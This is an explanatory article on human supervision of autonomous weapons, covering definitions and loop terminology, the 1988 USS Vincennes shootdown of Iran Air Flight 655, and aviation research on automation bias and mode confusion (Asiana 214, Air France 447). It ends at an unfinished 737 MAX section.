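# Human oversight and operator misunderstanding in lethal autonomous weapon systems

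## How people supervise weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can find a target and attack it without a person ordering that particular attack. The oldest examples are air defences, the guns and missiles that protect a ship, a base or a city against aircraft and incoming missiles. One is Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that the US military developed in the 1970s to defend ships at close range, and it can open fire by itself. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, cites a count of at least 89 armed forces that operate air defences of some kind. Armed forces put people at the consoles partly to catch the machine's mistakes, but these operators do not always catch them. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries with crews on duty twice shot down friendly aircraft.

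### Which weapons count as autonomous

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's policy directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires the department to update the directive again.

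Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, explains that the American categories are based mainly on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication, so a simple machine can qualify. Bode and Watts make the same point with a robot vacuum cleaner, a fairly simple machine that steers by its own sensors.

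"Select" also has a fairly exact meaning. If an officer designates a particular flight of enemy aircraft and leaves the missile to home in on one of them, the officer has selected the target. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, even if the machine found, tracked and ranked the aircraft and timed the shot. If the crew instead sets the machine to attack anything that moves like a ballistic missile, the machine selects the target and the weapon is autonomous, because the crew has named only a class of object. Under the directive, a class, or even one model of tank or aircraft, is too broad to count as a selected group.

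Two other kinds of system often come up in the same discussions. With a remotely piloted weapon, such as the MQ-9 Reaper drone, a pilot controls the aircraft and pulls the trigger from somewhere else. Target-recommendation software proposes or ranks targets for people to approve but does not fire. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon to connect operators with sensor feeds and algorithms, can serve this purpose. The boundary between such software and weapons is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would include some target-recommendation software.

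Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous from their descriptions alone. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, discusses the Bullfrog as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field. This gun system, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them automatically. Under the American definition, it is semi-autonomous if a person must approve each drone as a target, and autonomous if it can go on to fire at drones that nobody has approved. The same gun may well be able to operate either way, depending on a setting.

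### One engagement, step by step

A ship's radar detects an object over the sea when the reflected signal is strong enough to stand out from waves, birds and noise. The ship's combat system then opens a track, which is a record of the object's position, speed and, later, assigned identity. Each new sweep of the radar updates the track.

The next step is classification, which means determining what kind of object it is. Speed, height and path help distinguish an airliner from a cruise or ballistic missile. Identification is a separate task, which means determining whose object it is. It relies heavily on identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded radio query to an aircraft and reads its reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since it may be civilian, or its equipment may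 be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. Crews can also compare the track with known air routes, call the aircraft by radio, or ask another ship what it sees.

A person or a machine then decides whether to fire. The track must meet the test set by the rules of engagement, the orders on when, against what and on whose authority force may be used. If it does, the ship fires. The last step is to assess whether the shot hit, whether a second is necessary, and whether the object had been correctly identified.

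An error at one step of this sequence tends to carry into later steps. If the combat system classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, the rules for missiles apply, and a crew that follows them perfectly will still shoot the aircraft down.

During this sequence, a person can be in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine may carry out every step from detection to identification, but it fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine also decides and fires by itself unless a supervisor intervenes. Air-defence crews use this arrangement when they switch to automatic mode, in which the system engages targets that meet preset criteria. With a human out of the loop, nobody can affect the individual engagement once the weapon is active, though people have already chosen the area, the duration and the kind of target. The Israeli Harpy comes close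 to this arrangement. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target (in this case an enemy radar) and destroys itself in the attack.

In practice, a weapon with a person in the loop does not fire if that person does nothing, whereas a weapon with a person on the loop does. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, shows how easily the two can be confused in an imagined case written for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A drone reports that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when, with one second left, the drone fires anyway and kills six noncombatants. The operator had only a veto and a few seconds to use it, although the request for permission made it look as though the operator was in the loop.

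Officials and commentators use these phrases loosely. The Department of Defense counts weapons with a supervisor on the loop as autonomous because they can fire without further input, while the Congressional Research Service gives "human out of the loop" as another name for the whole autonomous category. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require this. Horowitz is right in the strict sense, because the directive requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a supervisor on the loop may also meet that standard. The official may have meant only that some person is always responsible.

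### Understanding, supervising and stopping

A person on the loop has three jobs, and may be able to do one of them but not the others.

To understand the weapon, the operator needs to know whether it will fire by itself at this moment, what criteria it is applying and which objects it tends to misidentify. Mode confusion is believing that a machine is in one operating state when it is in another. An operator who thinks the system is waiting for approval when it is in automatic mode will see no reason to hurry. The Department of Defense requires consoles to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and to give transparent feedback on the system's status. The weapon's limits are harder to show on a screen. Bode and Watts list knowledge of these limits among their conditions for real human control, and give the misclassification of tracks as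 an example.

Supervising takes attention and independent information. The supervisor is trying to maintain what is usually called situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The Modern War Institute article describes two opposite threats to it. During an attack, the machine may work faster than a person can follow, especially if they are watching several weapons at once. For most of a watch, though, almost nothing happens on the screen, and people are bad at staying alert in those conditions.

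Even an alert supervisor may have little independent information to check the machine against. An operator who checks a "hostile" label against the speed and height displayed beside it is mostly rereading the data that produced the label. A radio call to the aircraft, or a report from a different radar, is a real check because it could contradict the label. Without such a check, little counters automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The way the machine's output is presented also matters. Trabucco suggests that an operator told of a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy might respond differently from one told of a 5 per cent probability that it is not, although the two figures carry the same information.

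To stop the weapon, an operator needs enough time, the authority to act and a working control. A junior operator who doubts a track may need an officer's permission to hold fire, and that officer may be busy with another track. Jamming may cut the radio link to a drone, or the stop button may prevent the next shot but be unable to recall a missile already in flight. The Department of Defense uses the term "operator-supervised" only for autonomous weapons designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but this definition does not include a specific time limit.

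Views vary widely on how much power to intervene is enough. In April 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons asked states to ensure they can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner". Winter's commentary in JURIST cites a survey of academic proposals ranging from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks to direct control "at all times". The strictest of these would be very hard to reconcile with automatic mode, because armed forces use that mode when they expect attacks too fast for direct control.

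Bode and Watts argue that as designers handed more of the sequence to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and that their remaining role is both minimal and "impossibly complex". The tension they describe is real, because the operator does less than before but must still be ready to overrule, within seconds, a process that he or she did not carry out. Bode and Watts favour a treaty on autonomous weapons, however, and "impossibly" may overstate the difficulty.

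### How many seconds a supervisor has

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how little time a crew can have to identify a target. A missile flies towards a ship at 290 metres per second, about 1,040 kilometres per hour. The ship's radar detects it at 25 kilometres, and the ship must fire before the missile comes within 5 kilometres, which leaves 69 seconds. Suppose classification takes 10 seconds and the crew wants three 20-second identity checks, done one after another: an IFF query, a comparison with known air routes and a radio call. Together these steps take 70 seconds.

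| Seconds since detection | Event | Distance from ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radar detects the missile | 25.0 km |
| 10 | Classification ends | 22.1 km |
| 30 | First identity check ends | 16.3 km |
| 50 | Second identity check ends | 10.5 km |
| 69 | Last moment to fire | 5.0 km |
| 70 | Third identity check would end | 4.7 km |

The crew cannot finish all three checks. They are one second short, even without counting the time needed to make the decision, pass an order or press a button. They want the checks because they do not yet know that the object is a missile, and an airliner cruises at a speed not much slower than this.

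A radar with 5 kilometres more range gives the crew another 17 seconds, enough for the third check with 16 seconds left over. Two people can also save time by running two checks at once. Against a missile twice as fast, however, the total time falls to about 34 seconds, and the crew can complete only one check before they must choose.

The firing setting matters at least as much as the range. If the ship is in automatic mode and fires as soon as classification ends, the supervisor has no time for any identity check, even though the ship could wait another 59 seconds. If the system holds its fire until the last moment, the supervisor can finish two checks with 19 seconds left. But a ship that waits until the missile is 5 kilometres away may not get a second shot. So the people who choose the setting decide much of what the supervisor can do, perhaps months before anything appears on the radar.

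Four choices made before an engagement affect how likely a supervisor is to catch a mistake. Command structure determines who may order a hold and how many people must relay an operator's doubt before it reaches them. Training determines whether the operator knows which tracks the machine tends to misjudge, and which check to skip when there is time for only two. Interface design can make a check take five seconds or twenty, and can make the current mode obvious or easy to miss. The rules of engagement set how much evidence a crew needs before it fires. In air defence, they are combined with the weapons control status, a standing order on how certain crews must be of a target's identity. A strict status gives an unidentified aircraft more protection, but leaves the ship more exposed if the contact turns out to be a missile.

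## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship's radar and computers had tracked it correctly from take-off, and people decided to fire. Most of the evidence comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry.

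### What the Navy expected of Aegis and its crews

Aegis is a combat system that links a ship's long-range radar, computers, displays and missiles. When Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Fogarty's findings, he listed the system's strengths as long range, fast reactions, the capacity to track many targets at once and automatic sharing of tracks with other ships. The list did not include recognising an aircraft's type, which Crowe wrote was "still a matter for human judgment".

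Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf, arguing that Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles on shore that could reach a ship within seconds of launch. Others thought the ship was in the wrong place, including Eugene Carroll, a former commander of an aircraft carrier battle group. He complained in the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the Navy had taken a ship designed and trained for open seas and stuffed it "into a lake".

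About 35 people worked in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights. Investigators found them young and inexperienced in combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. The Navy had sent the ship at short notice, so the crew missed two of the usual exercises for the Gulf. In one exercise they completed, they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary traffic near an air base in the Philippines. They relied mainly on a coded IFF reply that only friendly military aircraft can give, which cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy aircraft.

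### From take-off to impact

American warships were in the Gulf to escort tankers during the Iran-Iraq war. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the warship USS Stark with missiles, and the Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military aircraft and airliners. Intelligence officers also warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

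At 9:45 a.m. on 3 July, the Vincennes's helicopter reported fire from Iranian small boats. The cruiser and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, approached the boats and opened fire at 10:13. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Times in this section are local, distances are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), and altitudes come from the ship's own data.

| Time | Distance | Altitude | Event |
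|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | Radar detects the airliner; the crew labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 ft | Radio warnings begin |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military transponder code and an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers's ship asks to fire at 20 miles; the task force commander agrees but orders a warning first |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
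| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of a falling altitude reach Rogers later in this minute |
| 10:24:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

During these seven minutes Rogers was mostly watching the boats. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and loose equipment around the room. A sailor had looked for the flight in the airline schedule and not found it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. At 10:21 an officer jumped up and called out a "possible" commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement went on.

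The crew also struggled with the firing controls. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times, but this had no effect because the junior air-warfare coordinator had not finished the authorisation sequence. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" before he had selected a weapon. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

### The military code

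The report of an F-14 came from the identification supervisor, who was reading IFF replies on a small separate device. When he selected a track, the device monitored replies from the distance where the track was at that moment, and it did not follow the track as it moved. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the device kept monitoring the area near the runway while the airliner flew towards the ship.

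The device picked up a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the crew had learned to associate with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, since layers of air over the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The main computer matched replies to tracks automatically, and for the airliner it only ever showed a code in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. Another operator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. This should have weakened the identification, though it did not rule out a fighter.

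A crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens at the front of the room, where everyone could see the label but not the single stray reading it was based on.

### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

The large screens showed each track's position, course and speed as symbols on a map, but could not show altitude as it changed. To find the altitude, an operator had to select the track and read a number from a small text display on the console. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to remember the previous number. The senior air-warfare officer's screen also showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide, so an airliner flying properly inside it, three or four miles from the centre, looked off course.

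When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the commanders, began to report that its altitude was falling. He repeated this whenever there was a gap on the voice circuit, and towards the end he was shouting. The senior air-warfare officer passed the reports to Rogers without looking at his own console, which showed the altitude rising. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

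Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the mismatch. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. They also believed he considered the junior air-warfare coordinator weak and had taken on some of the leadership himself, which gave his reports more influence.

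This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and the Fogarty report also offers a much simpler explanation. The coordinator may have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. Three other crew members supported his account, but nobody established whether they had reached it independently. Some of them remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through about half a minute after the missile hit it.

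Rogers had another explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes it based on interviews with him. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis merged the two records under 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then assigned 4474, which was now free, to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers recalled asking what 4474 was doing. By his account, an operator typed in the number and read out the A-6's data.

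Fogarty found no mix-up of tracks over the data link, meaning that two aircraft never held the same number at once. But Rogers described one number being used for one aircraft and then for another, and some of the inquiry's data fit his account. At 10:22, one operator called up the aircraft that now held the number 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered the supposed F-14 flying at about 445 knots, but the airliner never exceeded 385. Dotterway plotted the crew's recollections against the recorded data and concluded that they had conflated two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than the inquiry had supposed.

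The reused number cannot easily explain everything, because the ship's system dropped the second 4474 about forty seconds after that operator looked at it, probably before the coordinator began his reports at 15 miles. The reused number may account for the remembered speed and some earlier impressions of a descent, while a misread number or a fixed expectation may have caused the later ones. The recordings cannot settle the matter because they did not capture what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their own consoles.

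The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have decided whether the ship fired, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

### Who could fire, and on what evidence

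Only Rogers and his tactical action officer could release the ship's weapons. Rogers asked the task force commander for agreement, but the commander had no working data link and could not check the identification. In effect, the commander approved the Vincennes's own description of the aircraft.

The rules of engagement required positive identification before a crew attacked an aircraft, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. No single sign defined hostile intent, so the captain had to judge it from factors such as course, speed, altitude and the response to warnings. Supplementary orders stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack" and warned that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment, which made normal behaviour less reassuring.

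Some of the signs Rogers relied on were false, notably the military code and the descent. Others, such as a direct course towards the ship, were true but would have been true of many airliners leaving Bandar Abbas. The lack of an answer to the ship's warnings was weak evidence too. The Vincennes made five warnings on a military frequency, which an airliner would not normally monitor, and four on the civilian distress frequency. These identified the aircraft by course, speed and position, so a pilot might not have realised that they were for him. Fogarty thought the crew were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to be listening. Locking a fire-control radar onto the airliner was also meant as a warning, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects it.

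The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and watched the same aircraft. Her captain, Commander David Carlson, judged it no threat because it was not going to pass close to his ship, it was emitting no military radar signals, and he doubted that an F-14 was much of a danger to ships. He saw that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Two of his operators had already evaluated the track as a commercial flight. They said they told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember it. According to an account from the U.S. Naval Institute, Carlson learned only after the shootdown that his specialists had read the civilian transponder correctly.

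Correct information was available on two ships, but it did not reach either captain in a form that changed the outcome. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, since Carlson was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not coming straight at him. Still, it shows that a person could have looked at the evidence available that morning without concluding that the aircraft was an attacking fighter.

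### Objections to the captain and to the inquiry

Carlson, who became one of the best-known critics of the Vincennes, wrote that other officers had nicknamed the ship "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint "was not her long suit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Fogarty took nearly the opposite view of the final minutes, because Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was much closer. Fogarty took this as a sign that Rogers understood the consequences.

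The criticism applies more strongly to the surface fight, which occupied the captain's attention and made an air attack seem likely. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its boats had started the fight. Fogarty also found that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. In 1988 officials had said the ship was in international waters when it fired on the airliner. In 1992 the Pentagon acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters for at least part of the incident (Los Angeles Times, 1992), and Senator Sam Nunn called for an investigation. Crowe angrily denied approving a cover-up, according to TIME's *Sailing The Sea of Lies*.

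The first official accounts had other errors. Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving, outside the air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later described how Fogarty had contradicted him on each point. These errors look more like the crew's mistakes passed up the chain of command than inventions, since the ship's report that day also described a descending F-14.

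Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for the Gulf operation he was investigating. He had no flight recorder or wreckage from Iran, and his formal hearings lasted a week. He was still candid about the crew's errors, but he found nobody negligent. Crist gave the senior air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check the altitude, a private rebuke that would not have gone on his record. The Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's advice, according to the approval papers in the Department of Defense archive. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the decision to punish nobody surprised many naval officers.

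Crist also criticised how Rogers had organised his team. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, where the officer advised him, monitored the air picture for the whole force and radioed headquarters. That left the ship's own air-warfare desk to an officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training. Under the previous arrangement, an experienced officer at that desk might have checked the petty officers' reports before they went any further.

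### Would the machine have done better alone?

A human was in the loop when the Vincennes fired. Aegis can also fire under preset rules, but this time Rogers turned a key and other people had to press several buttons before a missile left the ship. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode, but under a "hold fire" order.

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the information in the ship's computers, he "might not have engaged". Whether an autonomous Aegis would have spared the airliner depends on the firing criteria somebody would have had to choose beforehand. The computers also held the label "assumed enemy", which an operator had entered because standing orders applied it to every track from Iran. An automatic system that fired on closing tracks with that label could have killed the same people sooner, while one that fired only on very fast tracks would not have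 fired on the Airbus.

The case is not a simple example of automation bias either. The crew believed one another about the aircraft's altitude over the machine's correct reading. The transponder error is closer to automation bias, because they accepted a device's reading without checking which aircraft had sent it. Bode and Watts argue that air-defence crews are unintentionally set up to fail, and the separate IFF device and the missing altitude display support their argument. But the senior air-warfare officer had the correct altitude in front of him and could have checked it at a glance.

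### TADMUS

Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty asked the Navy to study the effects of stress on crews, and Crist proposed measuring those effects in battle simulations. The largest result was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, a Navy research programme that ran for much of the 1990s and worked on displays and team training.

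Researchers in San Diego built a prototype display that plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so that the operator no longer had to remember earlier numbers. Another panel set out the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. Eight teams of experienced officers then worked through simulated missions in crowded coastal waters, using their usual displays with or without the prototype. With the prototype, they spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, identified more of the important contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the prototype reduces mistaken shots, which are far too rare to measure with eight teams.

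In one of the training experiments, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to notice rising stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams performed better than a control group in simulated missions. It is unclear how far these gains carried over to the fleet, where the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter in 2024. Volunteering information would not have been enough on the Vincennes, because the tactical information coordinator was already doing so at every opportunity and the crew needed somebody to check what he said.

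## What aviation learned about pilots who monitor automation, 1983 to 2019

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the tasks left to people more difficult. Her short paper, published five years before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, dealt mainly with industrial plants and reported no new experiment. Researchers and accident investigators have since tested much of her argument in aircraft cockpits, where pilots spend long periods watching automatic controls that rarely fail.

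### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks he or she understands well enough to specify. The operator therefore keeps the remaining tasks, which are usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to its new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for months may perform like a novice. Operators are also likely to have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations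 would lack that experience.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing and where it is heading. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out. A supervisor who must act suddenly has no time to do this and has to decide with very little information.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody must notice when an alarm fails. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called supervising such a computer "an impossible task", since the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and engineers may have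 installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

Bainbridge proposed several remedies, including regular manual control, simulator practice and machines whose failures are obvious. How much an operator can do about a fault depends on the time available. If the process can run for several minutes after the fault, the operator may be able to work out what has happened. With less time, the operator needs a heavily practised response. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

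A supervisor cannot possibly check every calculation an automated system makes, but often doesn't need to. A pilot can see that the aircraft is flying too slowly without following the autopilot's arithmetic. It is harder to know whether pilots will look, and whether they will understand what they see in time.

### Mode confusion and the causes of distrust

Airliners of the 1980s and 1990s had a flight management system, a computer that can follow a programmed route from take-off to landing. It has many modes, and some change without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how well pilots kept track of the modes.

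Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight in a Boeing 737 trainer. Most handled routine tasks well. The pilots were then asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, is still pushing the engines towards take-off power. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting it, they can move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. The other four included it at once, but one was only following what he thought was standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

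The pilots described this step rather than performing it, and some argued that they would have held the levers back by hand. The sample was also small, with twenty pilots on one type of aircraft. Still, some pilots could explain the modes correctly after the flight but had failed to use that knowledge during it, so a written test would have missed the problem. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that designers were adding modes without helping pilots keep track of them.

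Too little reliance on automation can be as harmful as too much. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting it). They used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without considering its effect on the people who work with it. Disuse often follows false alarms, which can be very common even with an accurate detector. If a detector catches 99 per cent of real faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal checks, and one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is responding reasonably to experience, but will probably ignore the real one too.

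### The Skitka and Mosier experiments

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues measured how often people made errors by following an automated aid. Skitka described one of their experiments in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

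The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65 per cent). They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events correctly when the actual figure was 94 per cent.

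Users of the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the other group. That trade-off is less attractive in air defence, where errors are not equally serious and one wrong engagement can kill hundreds of people.

A follow-up with 144 students tested some remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some had instructions that they must verify every recommendation, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures had a significant effect on errors. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced the wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 out of six under the usual training to 2.59. They still followed 43 per cent of them, and the explanation did not reduce missed events. The second student in each pair was also doing multiplication problems, which weakens the result for pairs.

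Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a cockpit display showed a false message of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

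In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly improve it either. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis and may reflect the kind of pilots they were. A rule that holds a weapon's operator responsible for every shot may therefore increase checking less than intended.

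### Asiana 214: a misunderstood autothrottle

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by the Korean airline Asiana struck a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco in good visibility. Three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the sequence of events in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

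The aircraft was too high on its approach to the airport. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

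At 500 feet the Asiana aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but its engines were idling and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. Under Asiana's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late. Three seconds before impact it was flying at 103 knots, according to AIN (2014), an aviation news service.

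AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that the pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far. The NTSB's full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), describes the system's intricate logic. Each pilot had a flight director, a display that shows how to steer. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then turning one back on. This crew did roughly that, but never had both switches off at the same moment. If they had, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots.

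The NTSB put the crew's mistakes first in its statement of probable cause, and listed the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in manuals and training as contributing factors. Asiana put more of the blame on the design, and it had some support. Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change* reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had "strongly encouraged" Boeing in 2011 to let the 787's autothrottle "wake up" in all modes. According to FlightGlobal, an FAA test pilot had also expected the 787's autothrottle to wake up when the speed fell. The misunderstanding explains why the speed began to fall, but it does not fully explain why three pilots failed to act for so long, since any of them could have read the airspeed without knowing the mode. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

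### Air France 447: a sudden handover

Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The Airbus A330's speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a setting with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two co-pilots had to take over.

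The French investigation authority, the BEA, found in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the pilot flying made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and that the crew did not connect the missing speed readings with the procedure for that fault. The aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It was already stalled when the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first false readings, killing all 228 people on board.

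This is close to the takeover that Bainbridge described. The pilots had been supervising a stable flight and suddenly had to fly by hand, with unreliable instruments, in a situation they rarely practised. They had much longer than the 69 seconds in the earlier example of a ship facing a missile, although they could have saved the aircraft during only part of the descent. More time might not have helped, because the crew had misunderstood the problem.

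### The 737 MAX: a safety case that relied on the pilots

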